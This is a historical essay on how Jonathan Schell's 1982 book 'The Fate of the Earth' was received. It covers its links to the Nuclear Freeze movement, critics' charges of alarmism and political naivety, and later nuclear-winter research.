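# The Reception of Jonathan Schell's The Fate of the Earth, from 1982 to Today

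## The New Yorker articles, the bestseller and the Nuclear Freeze, 1982

Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* is a book about nuclear war and possible human extinction. Schell, an American journalist who had earlier reported from Vietnam, first published it as three long articles in The New Yorker in February 1982. Knopf published it as a book in April, and by May it was a bestseller. It appeared in the middle of the largest wave of protest against nuclear weapons the United States had yet seen. Readers have disagreed ever since about how much the book contributed to the protests and whether Schell was right.

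Schell wrote at a bad moment in the Cold War. By his count, the world held some fifty thousand nuclear warheads with a combined yield of about 20,000 megatons, equal to 20 billion tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of 12,500 tons. Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan at the end of 1979, and President Jimmy Carter had responded by threatening to use nuclear arms if the Soviet Union moved on to dominate the Persian Gulf, according to The Nation's *Remembering June 12* (2007). In 1980 the United States shelved SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. NATO planned to place 572 new missiles in Western Europe, within range of the Soviet Union.

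Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981 and began a large nuclear buildup, and members of his administration talked about nuclear war as something a country might fight and survive. *Calling to Halt*, by the historian Bradford Martin, collects some of their remarks. Reagan mused about an exchange of battlefield weapons that would stop short of all-out war. His secretary of state, Alexander Haig, mentioned a NATO option of exploding a nuclear warhead as a "demonstration". Thomas K. Jones, a deputy under secretary of defense, advised Americans to dig a hole, cover it with a couple of doors and pile three feet of dirt on top: "If there are enough shovels to go around, everybody's going to make it." Strobe Talbott, discussing the Jones interview in *Time* (1982), pointed out that earlier administrations had also looked for ways to fight a nuclear war, but complained that this one talked about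 it too often and too provocatively.

American policy rested on nuclear deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. A first strike is a nuclear attack that opens a war, and a second strike is the victim's retaliation. For deterrence to work, each side must believe that the other, even after the worst possible first strike, could still destroy the attacker's society with a second strike, and would do so. Oddly, this gives each side an interest in the safety of its enemy's missiles, because an enemy who fears losing them may fire first in a crisis. It also makes bomb shelters dangerous, because a country that expects its people to survive retaliation might be tempted to attack.

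### The three essays

The first and longest essay, "A Republic of Insects and Grass", describes a nuclear war. Schell worked from government reports, a Japanese study of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and his own interviews with scientists. He begins with a single bomb, which produces a burst of radiation, an electromagnetic pulse that disrupts power and communications, a flash of heat, a blast wave and, if it explodes near the ground, heavy local fallout. He imagines bombs of one and twenty megatons over New York, then an attack on the whole country, then the effects on the planet. Fallout would drift around the world, dust would cool the climate, and the explosions would thin the ozone layer, which keeps out much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The extra ultraviolet light could blind animals and insects and kill the algae at the base of the ocean food chain.

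From all this Schell concluded that a full-scale nuclear war might end the human species. He said it would misrepresent the evidence just as much to call extinction certain as to rule it out.

"The Second Death" argues that human extinction would be worse than any other disaster. The first death is each person's own, and the second is the death of the species. The philosopher Jeff McMahan summarized the argument that July in *The End of the Future*, a review for the London Review of Books. Schell distinguished two losses: people now alive would die early, and all the people who might have come after them would never exist. He thought the second loss much greater. Part of his case was that the living make art, marry and start long projects on the assumption that others will follow, and that without it their lives would become "twisted, empty and despairing". But he denied that future people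 matter only because of what they mean to the living, and wanted them born "for their own sakes".

In "The Choice" Schell turned to deterrence, and asked his readers to picture the leaders of a country that a first strike has just annihilated. They sit in bunkers, or in aircraft with nowhere to land, and still command missiles and submarines, but they have no obvious reason to use them. The threat of retaliation was meant to prevent the first strike, which has already happened. A second strike can't defend a nation that is gone, and it might kill everyone else. So once deterrence has failed, the leaders have no rational motive to carry out the threat on which it rested. Schell thought the strategists partly recognized this. Herman Kahn, a nuclear theorist, had recommended that leaders make an irrational commitment to retaliate, and the economist Thomas Schelling had suggested leaving part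 of the decision to chance.

Schell traced deterrence to national sovereignty. He argued that states keep nuclear weapons to protect their independence and will want them as long as they settle disputes by force. Conventional armies would have to be abolished too, since a country losing a conventional war would build nuclear weapons again. His case for so large a change rests on the precaution argument that if extinction is possible and would leave no second chance, the possibility "must be dealt with morally and politically as though it were a certainty". Schell concluded that nations must disarm completely, give up sovereignty and create a political system for resolving their disputes peacefully. He did not describe that system, and he explicitly left the practical steps to others.

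### From magazine to bestseller

The articles ran in the issues of February 1, 8 and 15, which sold for $1.25 each. Two reviewers were struck by the advertisements printed beside the articles. McMahan mentioned the "luxurious living" on offer, and a writer in the Virginia Quarterly Review (VQR) noticed a smokeless charcoal broiler in a penthouse and a gold American Express card with the message "Speak Softly and Carry a Big Stick".

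In March, before the book went on sale, *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, an article in the newsmagazine Time, listed it among the most talked-about books of the year, but gave its title as "The Fate of the World". Two weeks before publication, another Time article, *The Fate of the Earth*, described it as a "highbrow blockbuster" under a headline that called it "powerful but flawed". Knopf's official publication date was April 26. The copyright page records a third printing in April, so Knopf had reprinted the book twice by the end of that month. It had 244 pages and cost $11.95. The Alternative Press Center's catalogue entry for *The Fate Of The Earth* lists a paperback issued by Avon the same year.

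The fullest record of the book's sales rank is The Bestseller Observatory's *The Fate of the Earth*, an online archive built on the lists in The New York Times Book Review. It shows the book entering the hardcover nonfiction list at number 7 on May 9, peaking at number 3 a week later, and spending 18 weeks on the list in total. A Middlebury College archive note to a New York Times review of the book (1982) also records a stay of "several weeks" but doesn't give the exact number.

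Schell's book was the most prominent of many about nuclear weapons on sale in 1982. Time reported in March that publishers had scheduled some 40 new books on nuclear issues before the end of the year. Pocket Books was rushing out 100,000 copies of *Nuclear War: What's in It for You?*, a primer by Roger Molander, who had founded an education group called Ground Zero. By the time Talbott wrote, later in 1982, about 250 books on nuclear weapons were available, more than ten times as many as a decade before. Few books are conceived and scheduled within a month, so many publishers must have expected the interest before Schell's first article appeared.

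The book may also have had a small readership among Soviet leaders. Augusto Lopez-Claros, who hosted Schell in Moscow in the 1990s, recounts in Global Governance Forum's *The Fate of the Earth and Jonathan Schell as A Historian* (2022) what two Russian guests said at a 1993 gathering in Schell's honor. The guests, one a former member of the Supreme Soviet, said that the Communist Party's Central Committee had ordered a translation and circulated one hundred numbered, top-secret copies among political and military leaders. They said they had borrowed one and read it over a weekend in a dacha. They also believed that the book had changed the minds of many top policymakers, but that is much harder to accept on the word of two admirers at such an event.

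### The first reviews

The historian Theodore Draper soon complained that the reception had been "rapturously favorable", and some of it was. Kai Erikson, a sociologist at Yale, reviewed the book for The New York Times Book Review and called it "a work of enormous force" (quoted by Lopez-Claros). Erikson wrote that it seemed at moments "to hurtle almost out of control", yet made people face the nuclear peril as no earlier work had. He was tempted to treat it more as a historical event than as a book. The psychologist David Barash, writing in the newsletter of the antinuclear group Physicians for Social Responsibility, found it "at once hauntingly lyrical and rigorously scientific". He thought that most people had never explored the idea of extinction, even in imagination.

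But Erikson also saw that Schell had left himself open to charges of "an almost romantic simplicity of vision". He supposed that Schell had knowingly taken this risk to get away from hardened habits of thought. Other friendly critics shared the doubt and were less forgiving. The anonymous reviewer for Kirkus Reviews (1982) thought it the most passionate of the antinuclear books and praised the plain prose and numbers of the first essay, but called Schell's remarks on science and scientists "facile" and noted that he offered no proposals for reaching total disarmament. Still, the reviewer suggested that Schell's extreme position would give more practical strategists room to argue from.

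The physicist Jerrold Zacharias, in *Weapons that can neither prevent war nor defend in war*, a review for Physics Today that August, likewise admired the book's account of the nuclear danger but doubted its political remedy. Zacharias had advised presidents on science from 1952 to 1964. He had lived with the fear of atomic bombs since July 1945 and had not expected anything he read to add to it. He found the second essay heavy going but "ingenious, careful and profound". He thought a change in national sovereignty "at the moment sounds far from possible", and wished that Schell had looked at how countries keep particular quarrels from escalating.

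The oddest review appeared in VQR. The reviewer admired the book greatly but agreed with little of it. Every American voter, the reviewer wrote, should read it along with James Fallows's *National Defense*, a critique of Pentagon spending. Schell's first essay had shaken the reviewer badly, but the reviewer still recommended ordinary defense policies: a freeze on building nuclear weapons, a return to the military draft, and a small submarine force as the only American nuclear deterrent until a disarmament agreement. The submarine proposal is a form of minimum deterrence, which means keeping only the nuclear weapons needed to make an attack on oneself suicidal. Schell had spent much of his third essay arguing that such a threat makes no sense. The reviewer expected world order under law to arrive, but not in the lifetime of anyone reading.

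McMahan was one of the few who challenged the second essay. He shared Schell's concern for future generations but did not think that Schell had justified it. He argued that if extinction is terrible because it denies life to a great many people who would have been glad of it, then failing to settle a second planet, and so to double the number of future people, would be just as terrible. McMahan doubted that Schell would accept this. Schell seemed to care that humanity should continue through time, and the number of happy lives does not explain why that should matter more than spreading through space. This is a serious objection to the argument as Schell stated it, but it weakens the practical conclusion less, since someone can be sure that extinction would be a catastrophe without having a theory of why.

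### The book and the movement

The Nuclear Freeze was a proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and the American movement for it soon took the same name. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* (2010), traces it to Randall Forsberg, a young defense researcher who spoke to a meeting of peace groups in December 1979. Several of the groups already wanted the United States to halt production on its own. Forsberg told them that if they asked both countries to stop, most Americans would agree. She and three peace organizations published her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in April 1980, almost two years before Schell's articles. His book therefore could not have "instigated the nuclear freeze movement", as Fandom's *The Fate of the Earth*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of military history,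 claims.

Voters first weighed in on a freeze in November 1980, when activists in western Massachusetts put the question on the ballot. In *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level*, an interview held by the broadcaster WGBH, one organizer remembered the ballot question as "a marvelous tool for educating people", with house meetings, rallies and television spots. The freeze carried 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it, in the same election that made Reagan president. In March 1981, sixteen more towns in Vermont and New Hampshire passed freeze measures, and the movement held its first national conference in Washington. The national press reported little of this. In another WGBH interview, a speaker recalled that in 1980 and 1981 people thought there was no movement because there was no news of one.

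From 1982 on, the book and the freeze movement are hard to separate. Representative Edward Markey introduced a freeze resolution in the House in February, the month The New Yorker published Schell's articles. In March, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for a freeze, and Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield announced a resolution in the Senate. Molander's group held Ground Zero Week from April 18 to 25, with events across the country to show that American cities had no defense against nuclear attack. Schell's book was published on April 26, the day after Ground Zero Week ended.

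On June 12, during a United Nations special session on disarmament, demonstrators marched to Central Park in New York for the largest political rally in American history up to that time. Martin puts the crowd at about 750,000 and Wittner at nearly a million. The House narrowly rejected a freeze resolution in August. Wisconsin voters approved one in September, and in November so did voters in eight of the nine other states with a freeze on the ballot, though the margin in California was only 52 to 48 percent. About eighteen million Americans voted on the freeze that fall, 60 percent of them in favor. The House passed a diluted, nonbinding resolution in May 1983.

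Most people who tried to explain the surge at the time attributed it to the American and Soviet governments. Time said the main reason was a growing worry that the two countries' leaders were moving toward a confrontation. Talbott held the Reagan administration largely responsible, both for the freeze votes and for the sudden market in nuclear books. McMahan also gave Reagan and his associates "most of the credit", but added that the American campaign had drawn "considerable inspiration" from Schell's articles. Schell himself indicated that public concern had begun to grow before the book appeared, writing on its second page that "only very recently" had there been signs of public opinion "stirring awake" in Europe and the United States.

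The audience clearly took up the book. The sociologist Dennis Wrong, writing in Partisan Review (1983), called it "almost instantly a scriptural text for the current peace movement" and reported that demonstrations, and even organized protest groups, had named themselves after it. Wrong was no admirer of the book, which makes him more believable on this point. Carlotta Collette recommended the series to readers of the magazine RAIN (1982) with the words "You may decide to try to save your life." In the Senate, Alan Cranston of California accepted the extinction claim using the precaution argument. Global Governance Forum's *Jonathan Schell* quotes him as saying, "It's an unprovable thesis, but we can't afford the experiment."

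It is less clear whether the book changed many minds. Wrong knew several people who said that it had converted them to abolition, the elimination of all nuclear weapons, but he suspected that they "had long been inclined to it". He offered no evidence beyond his acquaintances. The polls don't help much either. Wittner cites surveys in which support for the freeze averaged 72 percent in 1983 and nearly the same in 1982, but he gives no figure from before the articles. His history of the campaign does not mention Schell. It seems most likely that the book amplified a movement that already had its proposal, its organizers and its first victories. It offered a description of nuclear war that activists could give to their neighbors, and a reason to care that went beyond one's own survival. It also reached New Yorker subscribers who had never attended a town meeting on the arms race.

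The movement that adopted the book asked for much less than its author did. At their 1981 conference, the organizers had deliberately kept to a single demand, against the wishes of some who wanted to oppose militarism in general. Martin reports that Forsberg wanted the movement to be "very middle class". Her Call would have left the two superpowers with equal arsenals, as a first step toward reductions, and did not challenge national sovereignty. Near the end of the book, Schell did endorse a freeze as what the situation called for "at a minimum". His freeze covered only further deployment, while Forsberg's also covered testing and production, but his was to bind every country, including those that had no bomb yet. He thought it would be "even better" to halve the superpowers' arsenals, as the diplomat George Kennan had proposed. But he believed survival ultimately required all nations to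 disarm, giving up conventional weapons too, and to find a political substitute for war. If people lost sight of those goals, he warned, they "might sink into self-deception, imagining that inadequate measures would suffice to save us."

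## Charges of alarmism and apocalyptic rhetoric, 1982 and 1983

Schell wanted much more than a freeze because he thought a nuclear war might leave nobody alive. Many readers who shared his fear of war did not believe this. In 1982 and 1983, a weapons designer, a peace activist and a sociologist each accused him of exaggerating the danger.

### The extinction claim and the precaution argument

Schell began by estimating the size of a Soviet attack. Published estimates put the maximum yield of the Soviet Union's long-range forces at more than 17,000 megatons. He guessed that the true figure was about two-thirds as large, and that the Soviets would hold some 1,000 megatons in reserve. That left roughly 10,000 megatons to use against the United States. The physicist Henry Kendall told him to picture ten thousand bombs of one megaton each. Two thousand would go to missile silos and a couple of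 hundred to other military targets, and the rest could hit every community of 1,500 people or more.

Schell calculated that if all the bombs exploded on the ground, fallout would expose the country to an average of more than 10,000 rems in the first week. A radiation dose of about 500 rems kills half of healthy young adults, and 1,000 kills everyone. Cattle die at lower doses than people, while grasses can survive several thousand rems and some insects nearly 100,000, hence the title "A Republic of Insects and Grass".

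These effects would destroy one country. To kill the whole species, they had to reach people far from any target, and Schell had less evidence for that. Worldwide fallout would not be enough. A 1975 report by the National Academy of Sciences estimated that it would give each person in the Northern Hemisphere four rems over twenty to thirty years and raise the death rate from cancer by two percent. Schell called this moderate compared with the other effects. He expected ozone loss to cool the earth by at most about one degree Fahrenheit, and dust and smoke to cool it by one more. That might end wheat-growing in Canada, but it would not cause human extinction. So he relied mostly on the ultraviolet light that a thinner ozone layer would let in, and on how much remained unknown. He argued that the various kinds of damage would interact in ways nobody could foresee, and that scientists would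 probably discover more effects.

Schell also listed reasons to doubt that humanity would become extinct. A nuclear war might never happen. If it did, the two sides might not use all their weapons, the global effects might be moderate, and the natural world might prove resilient. He called these "substantial reasons" for thinking that humanity would survive, or even that extinction was unlikely.

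Under his precaution argument, however, the likelihood did not matter. The risk of extinction might be fractional, he wrote, but the stake is infinite, and "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". This amounts to a claim about expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size:

expected loss = p × L

If the loss from extinction is infinite, the expected loss is infinite at any probability above zero. It stays infinite even if a critic shows that the chance of extinction is one in a thousand, rather than the one in ten Schell's readers had imagined. Several of his critics missed this and wrote as if his argument required extinction to be likely.

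But by this reasoning, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is as bad as an even chance, because both have an infinite expected loss. Reducing the risk wouldn't count as progress either, since a treaty that cut the probability from ten percent to one percent would leave the expected loss infinite. Schell's own remedy, abolition, would also leave it infinite, because he believed that people would always know how to build nuclear weapons and could rebuild them.

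The argument works better if the loss is enormous but finite. If extinction is a thousand times as bad as a war that kills 500 million people, a one percent chance that such a war would end the species adds ten times as much expected loss as the deaths. A one-in-a-million chance adds only a thousandth as much as the deaths. The probability of extinction therefore matters again, and so does the dispute over Schell's facts.

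### A weapons designer's objections

Samuel Cohen, a physicist who had spent his career designing and analyzing nuclear weapons, reviewed the book for the libertarian magazine *Reason*. In "Irresponsible Warnings", he ignored Schell's philosophy and politics and called Schell's account of nuclear war "grossly in error".

Schell's 20-megaton bombs annoyed Cohen most. Schell had described one exploding over New York, said that the Soviet Union was thought to have at least 113, and written that one could cause second-degree burns over 2,460 square miles. Cohen thought the three significant figures absurd: "We cannot predict these effects to even one significant figure." He added that the Soviets had not tested at the 20-megaton level for almost twenty years. Since 1974 they had pledged to keep their tests below 150 kilotons, less than one percent of that yield. Cohen concluded that the United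 States and the Soviet Union were both moving to much smaller warheads.

Cohen's complaint about precision is fair, but if nobody can predict the burn area exactly, it could be larger than Schell's figure as well as smaller. His accusation that Schell decided for himself which bombs the Soviets had is weaker. Schell had said that most of his figures for the two arsenals came from a standard yearly survey by a London research institute, and that neither government published its total yield. Cohen also insisted that Americans knew very little about the Soviet stockpile, yet he treated a lack of evidence as grounds for saying that the biggest bombs were gone. An end to testing doesn't show that anyone dismantled them. In any case, the nationwide attack that Kendall outlined for Schell used one-megaton bombs.

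Cohen's other main charge was that Schell wrongly assumed the Soviets would aim at the American population. Cohen quoted *Military Thought*, the journal of the Soviet General Staff, which said the aim was to destroy weapons and paralyze military production, and denied any wish to turn economic regions "into a heap of ruins". This counts against Schell, who built his main scenario on an attack that Soviet officers said they did not plan. But the attack they described could still harm many civilians. Schell reported government studies in which strikes on military sites alone caused more than twenty million casualties, and factories tend to be in populated areas.

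Reason returned to the subject in August 1982 with *Don't Plan to Die*, which examined how a family could survive an attack and grouped Schell's bestseller with other "lurid stories" about the end of the species.

### An objection from inside the peace movement

Brian Martin, a peace activist who worked in the mathematics department of the Australian National University, thought the peace movement should check its own claims because military analysts were unlikely to do so. In *The fate of extinction arguments*, Martin (1983) called Schell's book the first carefully argued case that nuclear war might well cause extinction, then tried to refute it. He submitted the paper to three magazines, but none published it. Most reviewers had praised Schell's account of nuclear war and doubted his politics. Martin disputed the case for extinction but agreed that national sovereignty was a root of the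 danger, though he found no political strategy in the book.

Martin started with ozone. The heat of a nuclear explosion makes nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine into nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone if they reach the stratosphere, 10 or 15 kilometers up. Only explosions larger than about a megaton carry them that high. Studies in the mid-1970s had found that 10,000 megatons could halve the ozone over the Northern Hemisphere for a few years. But since then both superpowers had been replacing their largest warheads with greater numbers of smaller ones, so Martin thought the danger had become negligible. He doubted that even a halving would blind people and animals, because sunlight at the equator passes through only about half as much ozone as at middle latitudes, and blindness is not known to be more common there.

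On fallout, Martin pointed out that not every bomb would explode on the ground, that many areas would escape heavy contamination, and that most American houses had basements, which could cut the radiation by a factor of ten or more. A basement alone would not save anyone in Schell's scenario, since a tenth of 10,000 rems is still a fatal 1,000. Basements would matter only if the attack were also smaller, as Martin expected. He put the Soviet arsenal at around 7,500 megatons and doubted that even half of it could reach the United States, because some weapons would fail and American forces would destroy others before launch. If 3,750 megatons arrived and the fallout shrank in proportion, the average dose would be about 3,750 rems outdoors and 375 in a basement, which most healthy young adults would survive. Schell expected higher doses where people actually lived, so these averages make Martin's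 case look stronger than it was. By Schell's figures, three hundred one-megaton bombs could also destroy the cities that held 60 percent of Americans. Martin expected at least several tens of millions to survive, and he acknowledged that this would be a catastrophe.

Martin's best point concerned the rest of the world. He argued that if the Soviets used 10,000 megatons on the United States, they would have nothing left for Europe, China or Japan. Schell had asserted that "tens of megatons" would annihilate most European countries, but Martin found no argument for this. He estimated that the direct effects could kill perhaps 500 million people in the worst case, and that a breakdown of farming or trade might kill several hundred million more. About 4 billion people would survive, most of them uninjured, chiefly in South America, Africa, India and Southeast Asia.

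Martin had read the same studies as Schell and found nothing in them to suggest that extinction was more than a remote possibility. He thought Schell consistently chose the worst interpretation, labeled it a possibility, and later wrote as though it were certain. For example, Schell conceded that it is hard to predict what form fires would take after an explosion, but he took it almost for granted that they would merge into a mass fire.

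Martin also thought that fear was bad for the movement and a poor basis for decades of political work. Activists who assumed that people did nothing because they were not frightened enough would keep raising the number of deaths they predicted, and the result might be "paralysis rather than action". He offered no evidence for this, and the freeze campaign of 1982 did not look paralyzed, although its success is little evidence of commitment over decades. Schell had seen part of this problem himself, writing that facing the nuclear danger makes people feel sick and that they feel well again when they stop thinking about it. He described the horrors anyway, because he thought nobody could respond sensibly to a danger they refused to look at.

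### Scripture, abortion and Orwell

Dennis Wrong (1983) agreed that citizens had every right to voice their fears of nuclear war, but he distrusted the language of The Fate of the Earth, which the antinuclear movement had adopted as its scripture. He reported that several of Schell's own authorities explicitly denied that a war might leave no survivors. The talk of a dying planet reminded him of recent environmental campaigns against spray cans and supersonic jets, and of earlier "suburban uplift" in The New Yorker. He even objected to the title of the first essay because it brought to mind a summer meadow. Most of this criticism is guilt by association. The campaign against spray cans helps explain how readers had learned to worry about ozone, but it is not evidence about what a nuclear war would do to the ozone layer.

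Wrong's comparison with the anti-abortion movement has more substance. Schell dwelt so long on the wrong done to people who would never be born that he sounded to Wrong like an opponent of abortion. In Partisan Review, Wrong acknowledged that Schell had tried to separate the two cases by distinguishing the many particular people who never get to live from the loss of any human future at all. Still, Schell's insistence on the survival of the species reminded Wrong of Noah's Ark, and he jokingly suggested sending a few people to the remote island of Tristan da Cunha with historical records and no physics textbooks. The joke exposes a difficulty. If extinction is incomparably worse than the death of almost everyone, a well-stocked refuge might be worth more than a good deal of disarmament. Schell could reply only that "there is no hole big enough to hide all of nature in," so the survivors would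 come out into a ruined natural world.

Wrong saw value in describing the worst, even when it was improbable. George Orwell had done so in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and had to spend some of his last months insisting that the novel was a warning and not a prophecy. But Orwell was writing fiction, while Schell, in Wrong's view, began by illustrating what might happen and by the third essay was treating it as likely. Martin had made almost the same complaint. Schell had announced part of this shift in advance, since he argued that people should, as a precaution, act as though extinction were certain. That is different from believing extinction probable, and it is often hard to tell from his prose which he meant.

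Wrong also worried that a book about the ultimate disaster would distract people from lesser ones. Schell mentioned only in passing the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries and the possibility of small nuclear wars. An argument that treats the stakes as infinite makes every finite danger look trivial.

### What later science did to the dispute

A few months after Schell's articles appeared, Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that fires started by a nuclear war would fill the air with smoke, an effect Schell had almost entirely left out. Martin, who cited their paper, reported that the smoke could cut sunlight by a factor of 2 to 150 for several months. He thought this threatened one season's crops and might cause famine in some regions, but he kept his estimate of 4 billion survivors.

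In 1983 a group that included the astronomer Carl Sagan gave the name "nuclear winter" to the cooling and darkening of the earth by smoke from fires started in a nuclear war. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, a history of the dispute, explains that soot high in the atmosphere absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it, which keeps the soot aloft for years, above the rain that would wash it out. The early models predicted twilight at noon and freezing temperatures in summer.

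Schell had correctly predicted that his list of effects would turn out to be incomplete, and he was right to fear for people far from the targets. But he had allowed for a temperature change of only about one degree Fahrenheit from dust and smoke, so he had missed the best reason for that fear. The finding weakened Martin's argument more, because his billions of survivors lived in places that he expected the war to spare. It also made the move to smaller warheads less reassuring, because the smoke comes from burning cities, and a warhead well under a megaton can set a city on fire.

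Teams funded by American and international agencies then checked the models and found less extreme cooling, though still enough for a worldwide catastrophe. The physicist Edward Teller, Sagan's best-known opponent, did not deny that the climate might cool, but argued that too much was uncertain for anyone to know. Yet Teller himself had said in 1947 that one could imagine an atomic war that would "endanger the survival of man", a remark Sagan used as an epigraph in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983).

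Research revived in 2007, often on much smaller wars. Ross cites a finding that the United States and Russia, even with their reduced arsenals, could cause cooling as severe as that of the last Ice Age. Researchers have also returned to the question of ozone. *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* (Le Page, 2026) describes climate models in which a relatively small war in the tropics damaged the ozone layer as much as a larger war between the United States and Russia. This result undercuts Martin's view that smaller warheads had nearly eliminated the danger to ozone, and it supports Wrong's complaint that Schell neglected small wars.

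The most cautious recent assessment partly supports both Schell and his critics. Congress requested the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), whose committee reviewed existing research without running models and left out fallout. It found that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than countries now have, and that some had assumed the use of whole arsenals when about half was more likely. The committee's largest scenario has 2,000 warheads. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the advice at the launch was to pay less attention to extreme cases. Cohen and Martin had said much the same about Schell. But the committee also found large uncertainties at every stage from the explosion to the harvest, and these grow with each step. Nobody has good measurements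 of what would burn in a modern city, how much soot it would make or how high the soot would rise. This supports Schell's view that we know too little to rule out the worst.

Scientists disagree most about how high the smoke would rise. According to Ross, most of them accept that large amounts of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole earth. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies generally expect the soot to rise that high, while those at the American nuclear weapons laboratories doubt it. Ross thinks the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons has shaped their researchers' judgment, but he also says their criticisms can be sound.

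The highest death estimates come from researchers such as Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), which announces a lecture by Toon at Stanford, estimates that the explosions would kill hundreds of millions of people and fallout a tenth as many. A changed climate and the breakdown of society might kill ten times as many as the explosions, "approaching the population of the planet". Martin's estimate of 500 million direct deaths is consistent with these figures, but his estimate of 4,000 million survivors is not.

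Even so, a famine that kills most people is not extinction. Benton (2026), in *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100*, reported that a Lancet commission had listed nuclear war among the threats that could end "humanity as we know it". That might mean only the end of civilization, which Schell carefully distinguished from the death of the species. Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) described models in which staple crops in the Nordic countries fail almost completely for up to five years. None of these assessments explains how the last survivors, in the places least affected, would die. Schell's critics are still right that nobody has shown how a nuclear war would kill everyone, but he is also still right that it hasn't been ruled out.

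The United Nations is reviewing the evidence for the first time since 1988. In December 2024 the General Assembly created a panel, which now has 21 scientists, to study the effects of a nuclear war from the first days to decades afterward. The panel's report is due in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

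## Charges of political naivety, and Schell's answer, 1982 to 1984

Schell's case against nuclear deterrence depended on whether a country that had lost its cities in a first strike would have any reason to hit back, not on whether a nuclear war would kill everyone. Readers could therefore accept or reject this argument regardless of whether they believed his claims about fallout, ozone and extinction. Several of his best critics rejected it, and they were even harsher about his proposal that all nations disarm and give up their sovereignty.

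### Schell against deterrence

Schell began by arguing that sovereign states used to settle disputes by war. Two countries fought until one had no strength left and accepted the other's terms. Nuclear weapons make this impossible because neither side runs out of strength before both are destroyed, and their missiles can still be flying after the countries are gone. Schell thought conventional war between nuclear powers was finished too, since the losing side would turn to its bombs. States had therefore lost their usual way of settling disputes and, having found no other, threatened one another with annihilation.

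Schell took a comparison from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who likened battle to cash payment in a business that runs mostly on credit. A conventional army could deter an attack because it was ready to fight and might win. A nuclear second strike cannot win anything, so in Schell's view the threat of one was credit with no cash behind it, and an attacker who saw this would have nothing to fear. He called deterrence a "monumental logical mistake" and wrote that, by its own theory, neither side had a reason to refrain from a first strike.

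Within a few pages, Schell explained why neither side had launched a first strike. He wrote that the victim's leaders might want revenge and that nobody could predict what anyone would do once nuclear weapons had gone off, and he believed that the leaders of both superpowers felt "sheer aversion to the unspeakable act itself". These concessions leave him with the claim that strategists can give no rational motive for retaliation, which is much weaker than the claim that threatening retaliation doesn't work.

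His other complaint was about the purpose of the threats. Governments said that they kept nuclear weapons only to prevent their use. Schell answered that if this were the whole purpose, they could all get rid of the weapons, but that they also wanted to protect their interests, such as the West's supply of oil from the Persian Gulf. He compared the nuclear powers to people in a room with a single bomb big enough to kill them all. Each person owns valuables that the others want and holds a switch that can set off the bomb. They assure one another that only a lunatic would set it off, but whenever they quarrel over the valuables, they swear to do so unless they get their way.

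### Draper's essay

Theodore Draper made the most thorough attack in "How Not to Think About Nuclear War", published in *The New York Review of Books* on July 15, 1982. He spent much of the essay denouncing the Reagan administration's plans for fighting a long nuclear war. But he also classed *The Fate of the Earth* with *The Greening of America*, an earlier *New Yorker* success, and called them "political fantasy and millennial daydreaming".

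Draper first objected that Schell's argument required a totally devastating first strike, which nobody had ever attempted. The attacker would need complete surprise and would have to destroy American submarines and bombers as well as the missiles on land. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, in a letter that The New York Review of Books printed in September, agreed that a successful strike on the other side's weapons belonged to science fiction, since even carefully prepared space launches often went wrong. But this partly misses Schell, who never said that a first strike would destroy the victim's weapons. His annihilated country still has its missiles and submarines but no longer has a population to defend. Draper would have to show that much of the population would survive too, and even then the leaders might not retaliate, because doing so would invite a further attack on the survivors.

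He did much better with Schell's admission that it was "really an open question" whether the leaders would retaliate. The attacker would have to bet a whole country on the answer. Suppose that an unanswered first strike would gain the attacker G, that retaliation would cost L, and that the chance of retaliation is p. Striking pays only if

(1 − p) × G > p × L

If the loss from retaliation is a hundred times the gain from an unanswered attack, the attacker must be more than 99 percent sure that nobody will fire back. Draper made this point without the arithmetic, and he was right. Schell's own precaution argument strengthens it, because if retaliation might end the species and extinction counts as an infinite loss, no chance of retaliation is small enough to ignore.

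Draper also noticed that Schell's science undermined his case against deterrence. If a large attack would thin the ozone layer and wreck the natural world everywhere, the attacker would suffer even if the victim never fired back. And if nuclear powers can choose only between peace and annihilation, as Schell wrote, they have an excellent reason to choose peace. Draper said that deterrence thus returns "through the back door". The discovery of nuclear winter soon strengthened this argument, because smoke from an enemy's burning cities would also ruin the attacker's harvests.

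None of this shows that deterrence will last. The calculation above assumes that a government can have peace by not attacking. In a crisis, a government that expects an attack may think striking first is safer than waiting. Draper counted the fear of preemption as a restraint, since preparations for a surprise attack might lead the intended victim to fire first. Schell had treated the same fear as one of the most likely ways for a war to start. A war could also start by accident, whatever governments calculate. If the chance of a nuclear war were only 1 percent a year, the chance of one within a century would be about 63 percent. Draper admitted that deterrence was not foolproof, but he didn't say how long the world could rely on it. Schell thought a nuclear war was bound to come sooner or later unless countries got rid of their arsenals.

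Draper's charge that Schell was "tinkering with evidence" was weaker. In January 1980, President Carter had said that the United States would repel any outside attempt to control the Persian Gulf "by any means necessary, including military force". Schell took this as a nuclear threat, and Draper called his reading a wild and irresponsible exaggeration. But Draper left out Schell's other evidence, a newspaper report about a Defense Department study that the administration had apparently leaked. The study found that the United States should consider using nuclear weapons if the Soviets invaded northern Iran. Schell was right that Carter had made a nuclear threat, but he overstated it by saying that Carter had threatened to "unleash a holocaust", which assumes that any use of nuclear weapons would escalate.

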